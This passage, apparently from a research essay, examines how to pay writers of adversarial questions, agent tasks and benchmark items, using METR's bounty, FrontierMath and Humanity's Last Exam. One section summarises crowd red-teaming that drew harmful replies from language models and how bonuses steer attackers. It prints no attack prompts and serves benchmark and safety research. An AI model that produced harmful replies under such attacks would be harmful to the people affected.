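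One reply is that a single round is too short. If the developer retrains the model on each batch of failures, old tricks stop working and writers have to find new ones. Over many rounds, they may cover most of the task. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea over 20 rounds. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that either followed from it or did not. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool the same model throughout, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

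Writers in this experiment earned the bonus only if the model answered wrongly and the validators approved the statement. Three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and the statement was kept only if four of the five agreed. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. Validators kept 70% of those written without a model and 63% of those written against the retrained model.

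The researchers tested the trained models on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without a model. The model trained on ordinary data did better for the first four rounds. By round 20, the one trained on statements from the retrained-model group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Those statements also had a more varied vocabulary and resembled one another less. The fall in variety that Bowman and Dahl feared did not happen here, at least when the model that writers were trying to fool was repeatedly retrained.

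The reply has limits. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so a buyer who can afford only a few rounds should probably have writers work without a model. The experiment collected roughly 700 training statements for each paragraph, which no buyer could do across a whole field such as chemistry. All three groups' models did about equally well on test sets from other sources. Wallace and colleagues were also studying training data, while Bowman and Dahl were writing about tests. For a fair test of their own, Wallace and colleagues had experts write statements without a model, as Bowman and Dahl would presumably prefer.

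### What a successful question costs, and how large a bonus to offer

Bartolo and colleagues measured how long workers took to produce one question that fooled the model and passed validation. Writers without a model or a bonus took about 192 minutes, because only 0.63% of their questions succeeded. With both, the success rate rose to 1.86% and the time fell to 81 minutes, although each question took slightly longer to write (62 seconds instead of 57).

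Writers then got an assistant, a second model that suggested questions they could accept, edit or ignore. The fastest version was trained on earlier adversarial questions. It suggested an answer with each question and chose the questions that the target model handled worst. Writers using it succeeded 9.46% of the time and took 11 minutes per success.

At $15 an hour, the writing time for one success would cost about $48 without a model, $20 with a model and a bonus, and $2.80 with the best assistant. These figures exclude bonuses and validators' pay. But training on the cheapest successes gave a lower average score on the 12 outside test sets (55.2) than training on adversarial questions that people wrote unaided (58.8).

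Trained people can be faster. Romero Diaz and colleagues, who all had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language technology, needed about 26 minutes per success when working alone. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined time per success, and groups of three needed 74. At $86 an hour, the average that Mercor claims to pay, 26 minutes would cost $37. That is more than the crowd's $20, and these successes had not yet gone through outside validation.

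The three annotators also skipped any passage where they doubted they could fool the model, and they describe many of their successful questions as unnatural. Both are predictable when only successful questions count. A buyer can prevent the skipping by assigning passages and paying the base rate for an honest attempt at each.

A bonus has to be larger when success is rare. At a success rate of 1.86%, a $0.15 bonus is worth an average of 0.3 cents per question. To match Kaushik and colleagues' base pay of 15 cents per question, the bonus would have to be about $8, and more against today's stronger models.

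Older experiments on Mechanical Turk give some guidance on how much to pay, though none involved fooling a model. Mason and Watts found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. The form of payment mattered more than the amount. A quota, which pays for completing a set amount of work, got better results for less money than an equivalent rate per piece. For question writing, a quota might pay for a finished set of ten questions, one on each of ten assigned topics.

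*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a performance bonus did not by itself affect workers' effort or the quality of their work. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, raising the bonus for the second task improved both, and lowering it reduced both. Workers apparently judged the bonus against the previous one. A buyer who is unsure how much to offer should therefore start low and raise the bonus, because cutting it may lead to worse work than keeping it low from the start.

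*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses raised quality in some tasks. The bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, but the exact quality threshold for earning it mattered little. More effort also had to improve the work, as it probably does for a writer looking for an unusual inference in a passage. If a writer does not know enough chemistry to find a subtle question, a larger bonus will not help, and the money is better spent on recruiting someone who does.

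### When the failure is a harmful reply

Crowd workers can also try to draw harmful replies from a model. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 such attacks. They compared models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and four types: a plain language model; one instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that filtered its own replies; and one trained on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The last type became harder to attack as it grew, while the other three showed no clear trend with size.

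If the buyer pays a fixed sum per success and lets red teamers choose which models to attack, they will choose the easy ones, and the model with the best safeguards will get the least attention. The buyer can instead assign models or set a separate rate for each.

The same problem arises with kinds of harm. Anthropic's memo on this research lists clusters of attacks that include violence, adult content, profanity and misinformation. The red teamers judged their attacks involving misinformation more successful than those involving digital piracy. A uniform bonus would pull people towards misinformation, and the buyer would learn little more about piracy. A separate budget for each kind of harm would keep some effort on the less rewarding ones.

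The attackers gave these success ratings themselves. That may be fine for research, but someone whose bonus depends on a rating has a reason to be generous. There is no answer key to check the rating against, so a second person should rate the reply without knowing what the attacker stands to earn.

### Paying for the gap between people and models

For questions that ordinary people can answer, the buyer can base pay partly on whether other people answer correctly. *WinoGAViL* (Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, 2022) did this with a game. A player sees between 5 and 12 pictures, thinks of a one-word cue and marks the pictures that go with it. For the cue "werewolf", these might be a puppy and a full moon. A model and three other people then each try to pick the same pictures.

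Each attempt gets an overlap score, which is the number of pictures that both the solver and the player picked divided by the number that either picked. If the player marked two pictures and the model chose one of them plus a wrong one, the overlap score is 1/3, or 33%. The player's score for fooling the model is 100% minus the overlap score, or 67% in this example. The bonus depends on the fooling score, but the player gets no bonus unless the three people average an overlap score of at least 80%.

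| Score for fooling the model | Bonus if people average at least 80% |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | None |
| 50 to 59 | $0.03 |
| 60 to 66 | $0.07 |
| 67 to 79 | $0.18 |
| 80 or more | $0.27 |

Players wrote two cues for each set of pictures and could earn up to $0.61 for the pair. Two top bonuses total $0.54, so the remaining $0.07 is presumably base pay. Including bonuses, workers averaged $14 an hour.

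The requirement that people can solve the cue works like blind solving, because the three people never see the player's choice. A cue with no sensible answer fools the people as well as the model, so it earns nothing. Bitton and colleagues applied the same 80% rule when they chose cues for the benchmark, and ignored the model's score. They kept 3,568 of 5,982 cues, including some that the model had solved. Ignoring the model's score avoids selecting for wrong answer keys, and keeps some of the easy cues that Bowman and Dahl would want in a test. The annotation budget was $2,000, or about $0.56 per cue kept. People scored above 90% on the final set, and the best model scored 52%.

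The bonus still affected what players wrote. One reported targeting associations the model often got wrong. Another found the model too good at general knowledge and turned to metaphor. So the human condition protects validity, but coverage needs separate planning.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turn the same idea into a score for each question, called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. The chance that someone answers correctly is

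p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Here β is the person's or model's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled test-takers. When γ is close to zero, as is typical of an ambiguous question, everyone has about a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Sung and colleagues calculate p for a typical skilled person and a typical skilled model, and call the difference μ. They divide μ by 1 + δ, where δ measures how much the experts' chances of success vary. They then multiply by 1 + κ, where κ is higher for questions that separate skill levels well. Under their definition, κ equals 1 − e^(−γ).

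AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

If a question has difficulty 0.5 and γ = 2, a skilled person at 1.5 has an 88% chance of answering correctly and a skilled model at 0 has a 27% chance, so μ is 0.61. If δ is 0.1, the score is 0.61/1.1 × 1.86, or about 1.04. If the question is instead ambiguous, with γ = 0.1, the chances become 52% and 49%, and the score falls to about 0.04 even if δ is zero. A question with a wrong answer key also scores badly, because skilled people do not give the answer in the key.

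The team used the score to award part of $1,100 in gift cards as prizes in a contest for trivia writers. It chose trivia writers because crowd workers often wrote ambiguous questions. The trivia writers submitted 399 questions, and 182 remained after review by an expert editor and a series of live matches between people and models.

The score depends on which people answer the questions. Bamboogle, an earlier set of adversarial questions, scored −0.21, meaning that models beat people on it. But those people were crowd workers, and the sample human response to a question about who directed the highest-grossing film was "No idea". The new set's human answers came partly from teams of trivia experts. For an advanced chemistry question, the buyer would learn nothing from crowd workers' answers and would need a panel of chemists, which could cost more than the question itself.

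The score also falls as models improve. Another older set, TrickMe, had the largest gap in 2020 and lost much of it by 2024. A contract that pays for the gap should therefore name the models and the date. Otherwise, a writer who submits in March and waits until June for a decision may lose the bonus because of a model released in May.

### Paying for an item's effect on a trained model

A buyer of training data can pay for its effect on the model. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) describes such a scheme for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The scheme pays for each item in proportion to its *influence*, which is the model's error on a test set when trained without the item minus its error when trained with it.

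Suppose four items arrive in turn and the test error falls from 1.00 to 0.70, then 0.55, then 0.50, and stays at 0.50 after the fourth. At $1,000 for each unit of error removed, the writers earn $300, $150, $50 and nothing. The fourth item may be correct but repeat what the model had already learned. The payments add up to $500, which is $1,000 times the total improvement of 0.50, so the buyer can set the budget before collection begins. Early items tend to earn more, which encourages people to submit promptly.

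Richardson and colleagues prove that honest reporting gives each person the highest expected payment if everyone else reports honestly and each person believes that their own errors average out to zero. Someone who submits random numbers to save effort should expect to earn less.

Retraining a large model once for every item would be far too expensive, so the researchers use derivatives to estimate how the fitted model would change if an item counted slightly more. In the standard version of this estimate, the items' influences average to zero over the training set. That makes it useless for paying people, so the researchers add a correction term. Their proofs and formulas are for linear regression, which is a much easier case than a large language model.

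The scheme also needs a test set that the buyer trusts, and the people who write that set must be paid some other way. The content of the test set determines who gets paid under the scheme. Influence payments would have favoured the writers who faced a model if the test set had been Kaushik and colleagues' adversarial questions, but the writers who worked without one if it had been the news or trivia questions.

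## Pay that rises with difficulty

A flat bonus for fooling a model pays as much for a trick found in a minute as for a problem that took a month to construct. Buyers who want problems that take longer to construct usually pay more for harder items. METR gave two reasons for doing so in its bounty for agent tasks: difficult tasks take more effort to develop, and they provide more information about what an agent can do. The writer puts in the effort but the buyer is paying for the information, so a rate based on difficulty works well only if tasks that take more effort also provide more information.

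### Two rate cards

METR paid at least $300 for each hour it estimated a professional would need to complete the task, so a 10-hour task earned about $3,000. It could add up to 50% if the task was unusual, easy to run and relevant to the threats METR studies, for up to $4,500 in total. It did not count time spent waiting for a computation, and it could pay less for repeated steps and for steps that no test run had covered. METR did not specify how much less, so the table assumes half the normal rate.

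| A task that takes a professional 10 hours | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| All steps distinct and tested | 10 × $300 | $3,000 |
| The same, with the full bonus | $3,000 × 1.5 | $4,500 |
| 4 of the 10 hours repeat earlier steps | 6 × $300 + 4 × $150 | $2,400 |
| 3 of the 10 hours go on waiting for a computation | 7 × $300 | $2,100 |

Without the rule on repetition, a writer could turn a $300 task into a $300,000 one by generating more problems of the same kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could easily share the work.

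METR used the bonus partly to improve coverage. Under the February 2024 terms in METR's *Bounty*, a task could earn the full 50% if it tested an important ability that the collection covered poorly, but would probably earn no bonus if it resembled existing tasks. METR also paid in stages at that time. It paid $200 for a detailed specification it liked. When it approved a specification, it told the writer how much the finished task would earn, so a writer with an unsuitable idea lost only the time spent describing it.

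Epoch AI's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* is a job advertisement for people to write what became FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch, a non-profit research institute, offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus a bonus for each question, from $300 for the easiest it would accept to $1,000 for the most difficult. It expected a writer to earn about $10,000 a month, with about 80% of that coming from bonuses. To earn that much, a writer would need 8 questions a month at the top rate or 27 at the bottom rate.

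Epoch also expected each full-time writer to contribute 30 to 100 questions over a project of four to six months. Thirty questions at $1,000 each, or a hundred at $300 each, come to $30,000, which is $7,500 a month over four months or $5,000 a month over six. The $10,000 was an average from a pilot, and a slower writer would probably have earned less.

Writers on such a scale will compare how long each kind of question takes. The top rate is 3.3 times the bottom one, so if an easy question takes 5 hours and a hard one takes 25, the easy question pays $60 an hour and the hard one $40. A writer who cares only about money will then stick to easy questions. A pilot is a good time to have writers log their hours, so that the buyer can set the steps between tiers to match the time the questions take.

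Epoch's writers also had to review one another's questions, but they earned only their salary for that work. If a writer can earn $8,000 in bonuses in 160 hours of writing, each hour spent reviewing instead costs them $50 in bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that writers will put less effort into reviewing.

Some buyers want easy questions as well. In Nova-Math's call for writers, *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark*, a project with Korean government support pays per item in four tiers, from Easy to Challenge. METR also wanted an even spread of difficulty, but it asked for hard tasks first because it could often make easier versions itself by adding guidance or part of the solution.

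### When a long task is quick to write

One contributor to METR's collection reports spending less than 20 hours making a task that takes about 20 hours to complete, and finding the work fairly easy after years of building similar puzzles as a hobby. Most of the effort went into METR's required format and into recruiting and managing a tester. At $300 an hour, a 20-hour task pays $6,000 before any reduction or bonus.

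A task can take longer to solve than to write, or the reverse. A short program can scramble a company's sales records according to fifteen interacting rules, and an analyst might then need three days to work out the rules. A task about finding an intruder in an office network might take two hours to solve but a week to build, because someone has to create the network, the staff accounts and months of plausible traffic. If pay depends on solving time, the first task would earn about $7,200 and the second $600, so the buyer will receive many tasks like the first and very few like the second.

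Part of the writer's cost does rise with solving time, because somebody has to test the task. METR let writers and testers split the bounty as they liked. If a tester charges $100 an hour, a task that takes 10 hours to solve leaves the writer $2,000, or $80 an hour for 25 hours of building and formatting. The office network task leaves the writer $400 for a 40-hour week, or $10 an hour.

An earlier METR bounty, for code with very tricky bugs, paid for the contributor's time instead. The rate was $60 for each hour spent putting the code into the required format, with a minimum of $200. The bug had to take an experienced programmer at least 6 hours to solve, and ideally more than 20. Someone who already had a 20-hour bug and needed three hours to format it would have earned $200, a thirtieth of what the later rate implies. That may be fair pay for the formatting, but it gives no one a reason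 to construct a new task. METR seems to have been unsure about the rate, since it asked readers to say if they would take part for more.

### Grading by solving time

Tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed professionals on most of METR's tasks and ran 13 models on them. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in how often models succeeded. Timing people also provides some evidence that a task is valid, because a tester who finishes it has shown that a person can solve it from the instructions given. If only models have tried the task and failed, it could be impossible.

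How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At $300 an hour, a repair that takes a maintainer one hour is worth $300 by the maintainer's time and $1,500 to $5,400 by the contractor's. A contract therefore needs to describe the person whose time sets the pay. For debugging tasks, METR described a decent engineer who knows the programming language but has not seen the code before.

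The tester may also have a reason to report a long time. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor points out that the author and tester both earned more if the tester reported more hours. A tester who received a third of the bounty would gain $100 for each extra hour reported. The contributor was honest and trusted the tester, but was uneasy about the incentive. METR made the final estimate itself, and its *Quality Assurance* rules required testers to keep a timed log of their progress. Even so, the contributor found that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of their task and 10 for the hard version.

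Vague instructions also make a task look harder than it is. If a tester spends two hours working out what the author meant, those hours add $600 to the task's pay. The buyer should deduct that time and have the author fix the instructions.

The buyer can avoid the tester's conflict of interest by hiring people to do timed attempts at the tasks and rewarding them for speed. METR did this for its own measurements. Its advertisement for these workers, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. Kwa and colleagues describe bonuses for finishing successfully and for beating other people's times, with screen recordings to prevent cheating. This method may underestimate how long tasks take. The researchers averaged only the successful attempts, 286 of about 460, and encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, so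 the average probably leaves out slow successes.

Timing people is also expensive. In a reply to the contributor, a co-author of the METR paper put the cost at over $150,000. METR mostly relies on estimates for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. These tasks earn the most under an hourly formula, so the largest payments depend on the least reliable time figures.

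AI assistance makes the measurement harder still. *cyborg evals* argues that engineers accustomed to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. In its example, a task that took 8 hours in 2024 now takes 20, which would raise its price at METR's rate from $2,400 to $6,000. METR, however, encouraged its bounty testers to use AI, which would shorten their times. A rate card should state which tools the tester may use.

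### Grading by expert opinion or by model failure

An expert can rate a question's difficulty in far less time than it takes to solve it. Epoch promised to show writers its standardised difficulty criteria before they signed, so they could predict roughly what a question would earn. METR's writers ran a greater risk of a disappointing time estimate, because METR set it after they had finished the work.

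A writer can inflate an expert's difficulty rating by choosing an obscure topic. A number theorist may give the top grade to a question that uses unfamiliar notation from another field, even though a specialist in that field would find it routine. Writers who grade one another also have a reason to be generous, because they want generous grades in return. It helps if the grader works in the question's field, is paid a fixed fee and doesn't know who wrote the question.

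Questions that experts consider harder are not always much harder for models. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, with a programming tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath and over 28% of its hardest tier. But when Epoch tested a version of the model with a lower reasoning setting, the success rate was much higher on the easiest tier than on the other two. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports both results and notes that Epoch's own test of o3-mini at the high setting gave only 11% overall.

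The gap between 32% and 11% matters to a buyer who pays for questions that a model fails, because the same question can count as solved or unsolved depending on the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts. The payment terms should specify all of these as well as the model. The buyer should run the final test, since a writer could choose a setup in which the model does badly.

Epoch tied pay to model failure when it added a fourth tier of research-level problems to FrontierMath. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, a mathematician earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. Progress was slow, so in May 2025 Epoch brought 30 mathematicians together for a weekend. One of them, Ken Ono, posed what he considered a good doctoral-level question, and the model solved it in about ten minutes. The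 group eventually found 10 problems the model could not solve. If each problem earned the full reward, participants earned an average of $2,500.

Asok (2025) reports in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* that restating an algebraic geometry problem in the language of commutative rings could change how the model responded, although mathematicians move between the two languages with relative ease. A writer could therefore earn $7,500 by rewording a problem until the model fails, without making the mathematics any harder. Models were also poor at geometric reasoning, which gives writers who can choose their topics a reason to favour geometry.

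Sometimes the model reached the right answer by solving a much simpler related problem. Such a question may still be difficult when solved as intended, but the writer should close the shortcut. Trying questions on a model can therefore improve them, if the writer keeps the reasoning and fixes the flaw instead of just looking for another failure. The buyer should still have someone check the answer key before paying the reward. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

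### Paying for the work a package needs

METR's bounty paid out over $100,000. A note dated 18 November 2024 in the *Introduction* to METR's task guide announced that METR was accepting no new submissions. *Pausing the Bounty* gave no reason for the pause and invited people to propose ideas or build tasks as contractors. METR still needs tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* described even its enlarged collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of it. *Task Development Engineer* is a later advertisement for contractors to write new tasks, check existing ones and time themselves on tasks in their own field.

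Epoch also moved away from pay by difficulty in a later project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which collects unsolved mathematics problems. These have no solving time to measure, so contributors estimated how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success. Their answers ranged from a few weeks to ten years. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* launch post, they generally warned that these guesses were "quite possibly, no better than noise".

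Epoch AI pays mathematicians according to the work needed to package a problem. A mathematician proposes a problem, discusses the details with Epoch and may then receive a contract. The package contains an account of the problem's history and significance, an exact statement for the AI system, a short survey and a *verifier*, a program that checks proposed solutions. The verifier's complexity usually determines the pay, so a famous problem whose solutions are easy to check could earn less than a minor one that needs specialised software.

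Epoch AI controls for significance when it selects problems. According to its *About FrontierMath*, an editorial board of three mathematicians decides whether a problem is notable enough, and problems fall into four tiers from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Thomas Bloom, a board member, writes that mathematical tastes differ widely, even within the board. Such disagreement does less harm when a problem's tier does not determine anyone's fee.

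This arrangement pays for work on the verifier, which determines whether the item is valid. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. A contributor who spends an extra week getting a verifier right earns nothing more under a price based on difficulty, but Epoch's terms allow the contract to pay for that week. A contributor might propose an unnecessarily complicated verifier to raise the fee, so the buyer needs someone who can judge whether a simpler one would do.

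Contributors to Open Problems bring problems from their own research that they want solved, so they need no bonus for choosing hard ones. Most buyers lack this advantage. A professional question writer has no such interest in the answer, so a buyer who pays that writer only for hours or packaging must specify the difficulty in the contract.

### What contributors were told about FrontierMath's funder

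OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems. It has the solutions to all but 50 of them, for which Epoch planned to give it only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's high FrontierMath score on 20 December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians contributed.

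After a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to what contributors had not been told, Epoch AI apologised in the comments. It had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was paying, and it had not named the lab. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* added that the contract never prevented it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

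Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Some commenters replied that this missed the main concern, because a developer that holds the questions and answers can test many experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the questions. Someone who wrote problems to warn of dangerous abilities might then help bring them about sooner. One contributor said that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders could not check it. Another commenter thought the benchmark's value in informing the public probably outweighed the harm, but agreed that Epoch had made a mistake.

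These concerns affect how much people charge. Suppose a mathematician would write a problem for $300 if an independent institute kept it private, but would want $1,000 if a developer owned it. A colleague might also accept $300 from the institute but refuse the developer at any price. A buyer who hides the developer's role gets both problems for $600. The buyer saves money only because the writers don't know what they are agreeing to, and they may refuse to work for it again. The LessWrong discussion shows that some contributors cared about this, but not how many would have refused or how much more others would have charged.

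Raising the rate per problem does not always help, and it will not fill the gaps in fields whose experts stay away. Asok reports that many mathematicians ignored Epoch's early offers for fourth-tier problems because they did not know the sender and found the message hard to believe, or because the money did not interest them. Many also worry about lending legitimacy to companies' projects. The weekend meeting, which covered travel and paid a $1,500 stipend, attracted people who were already interested in AI, most of them from California.

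Epoch has since been more open. On its page for the 2025 meeting, it told prospective participants that OpenAI was paying and would have access to all but a held-out set of problems. For Open Problems, it discloses that Schmidt Sciences is a funder, that Epoch alone owns the benchmark, and that only OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers so far. A buyer can include the same facts in the first advertisement, along with whether a developer may use the items to improve its models, so that experts can consider them before naming a price.

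## Prize pools for benchmark questions

With a prize pool, the buyer fixes the total cost before any questions arrive, and experts decide whether a chance at a prize is worth their time. CAIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, used one in 2024 to build Humanity's Last Exam. From a pool of $500,000, they offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper.

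### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Writers submitted each question with its answer and a full solution. Before human review, a program put the question to several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question advanced only if every model got it wrong. One model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, because it might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change details, such as the number of answer choices.

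The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) described the results in *Nature*, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Their paper reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set from about 6,000 candidates.

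| Stage | Questions | Share of the previous stage | Prize pool divided by questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 70,000 | | $7 |
| Stumped the models and went to reviewers | 13,000 | 19% | $38 |
| Candidates after the first review | 6,000 | 46% | $83 |
| Final public set | 2,500 | 42% | $200 |

The last row slightly overstates the prize money per accepted question, because people who wrote questions for the organisers' private set could also win prizes. The questions were cheap compared with FrontierMath's, for which Epoch's lowest bonus was $300 per question, on top of a salary. The prize pool does not include what the organisers spent on reviewers and staff.

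For the writers, $38 is about 27 minutes' pay at the $86 an hour that Mercor claims is its average. That has to cover the time spent on questions that models answered correctly, and there were more than four of those for every question that reached a reviewer. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions won nothing.

The organisers kept changing the set after its release. Scale AI's leaderboard page for the exam (2025) describes an initial public set of 2,700 questions and an error-finding bounty that closed on 21 March 2025. The organisers removed the errors that readers had correctly flagged. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool.

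Mathematics makes up 41% of the public set, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences, and a mixed category have 9% each. A model that improves by ten points on the mathematics questions therefore gains 4.1 points overall, while the same improvement in engineering adds only 0.4. With only about 100 questions, the engineering score is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 4 points for a model that gets a quarter of the questions right, compared with 1.4 points for mathematics.

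The organisers wanted an emphasis on mathematics, so the imbalance is partly deliberate. But their rules would probably have favoured mathematics anyway, because a hard mathematics problem often has a short answer that a program can check. CAIS said that prizes might reward novelty compared with other questions, which could have helped coverage if writers had been able to see each other's submissions. A simpler remedy is to divide the pool in advance, with $62,500 for each of eight subject groups. The organiser would need the right to withhold prizes in a group with only weak entries.

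### Co-authorship as pay

The average prize money was so low that many writers presumably wanted something else, probably co-authorship. A research centre at Queen Mary University of London publicised two of its researchers as both prize-winners and co-authors of the *Nature* paper (Centre for Fundamentals of AI and Computational Theory, 2026, *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of "Humanity's Last Exam"*). The organisers also received thousands more questions when they reopened submissions after the first release, when the original prize deadline had passed.

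Co-authorship mainly rewards the first accepted question. CAIS promised to list people with more accepted questions higher among the authors, but moving up a list of about a thousand names is worth much less than getting onto it. This encourages many people to write one or two questions but few to write fifty. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the public set, averaging about 2.5 questions each. Having so many writers helps coverage because no one writer's habits can dominate the set.

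Co-authorship also attracts some professions more than others. A paper in *Nature* can help a doctoral student get a job, but a hospital pharmacist or a bridge engineer may have little use for one. Buyers who need questions from practitioners will probably have to offer money. A buyer can offer co-authorship only if there is a paper to publish, although the questions can stay private, as some did here.

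Writers earn the reward when a question is accepted, even if its answer key is wrong and nobody has noticed. Each submission carried the writer's name and institution, which the organisers hoped would encourage accuracy. But a thousand authors share the credit, so a faulty question is unlikely to do much damage to its writer's reputation.

### How many answers are wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that peer-reviewed publications directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, FutureHouse combined AI analysis with human review, then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

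One of its examples is the question of which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid, that some doubt it would behave like a noble gas, and that published lists of Earth's noble gases omit it. CAIS had asked writers to avoid trick questions, but this one passed every stage of selection.

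The organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, using several reviewers for each question and letting the question's author reply to objections. They reported expert disagreement on about 18% of the questions. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question to which at least one expert objected. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the counting rule.

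The two methods can err in opposite directions. A reviewer who searches the literature may reject a correct answer that comes from a contributor's unpublished experiments, and the organisers say they wanted such questions. They also describe a reviewer who confirmed an answer by finding a decades-old paper that others had missed. An author who replies to objections wants the question kept, and may talk a reviewer who has spent far less time on the subject into accepting a wrong answer.

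The organisers also say that some outside critics misread the multiple-choice questions, which ask only for the most plausible of the listed options. Some of the disputed answer keys may therefore be correct. But CAIS had asked for unambiguous answers that other experts would accept. A question may not meet that standard if one expert in the field still disagrees with the answer key, even if the key is correct.

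The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and then audited a second sample. Organisers, authors and auditors discussed each reported error until they agreed. Each sample had 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper, but 300 according to the earlier preprint by Phan and colleagues. With 200 questions, sampling error alone gives a range of about 11% to 21%.

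A team at Alibaba later checked all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution separately, and several models each tried every question eight times. Internal experts made the final decision and passed 668 questions without changes. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the others, and the internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 whose validity nobody could settle.

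Fewer than 73% of the questions were wrong, because many revisions corrected only the written solution, which has no effect on a model's score, and others fixed notation. The model scores give a better estimate. On text-only questions where the team had repaired the question or the answer key, GPT-5.2's score rose 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. Its score on the full text-only set rose 10 points. If the other questions contributed nothing to the 10-point gain, the repaired ones make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation for the other models in the table gives between 24% and 29%.

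About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore seem to have needed a repair that could affect scores. This is more than the organisers' 15.4%, even without counting any faults among the unsettled questions. Some of these repairs were minor, but a gain of 38 points suggests that many were not.

Dropping the unsettled questions also reduces coverage. Among questions that failed the first check, the experts could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities, and were uncertain about most of the rest. Engineering started with only about 100 questions, so a buyer who keeps only confirmed ones may have very few left in that field.

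### Incentive, filter or thin review

FutureHouse blamed the incentive created by requiring questions that models failed, which it argued led to trick questions that confused writers and reviewers alike. Zhai and colleagues give an example from computer science that fits this account. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. In theory the model accepts everything, so the answer is exactly 1. The answer key gave a value below 1, because different calculations on a graphics chip can produce tiny numerical differences. A model that gave the textbook answer would have failed, which would have helped the question pass the screen.

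But the screen could have produced a similar error rate without any change in how people wrote. Ordinary carelessness could put wrong answer keys on 3% to 5% of the 70,000 attempts. If the rate was 5% and models failed 98% of those questions, 3,430 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 26%, would have had wrong keys. A rate of 3% would give 16%. The calculation is rough because some attempts were revised versions of the same question, and the later reviews should have lowered the share.

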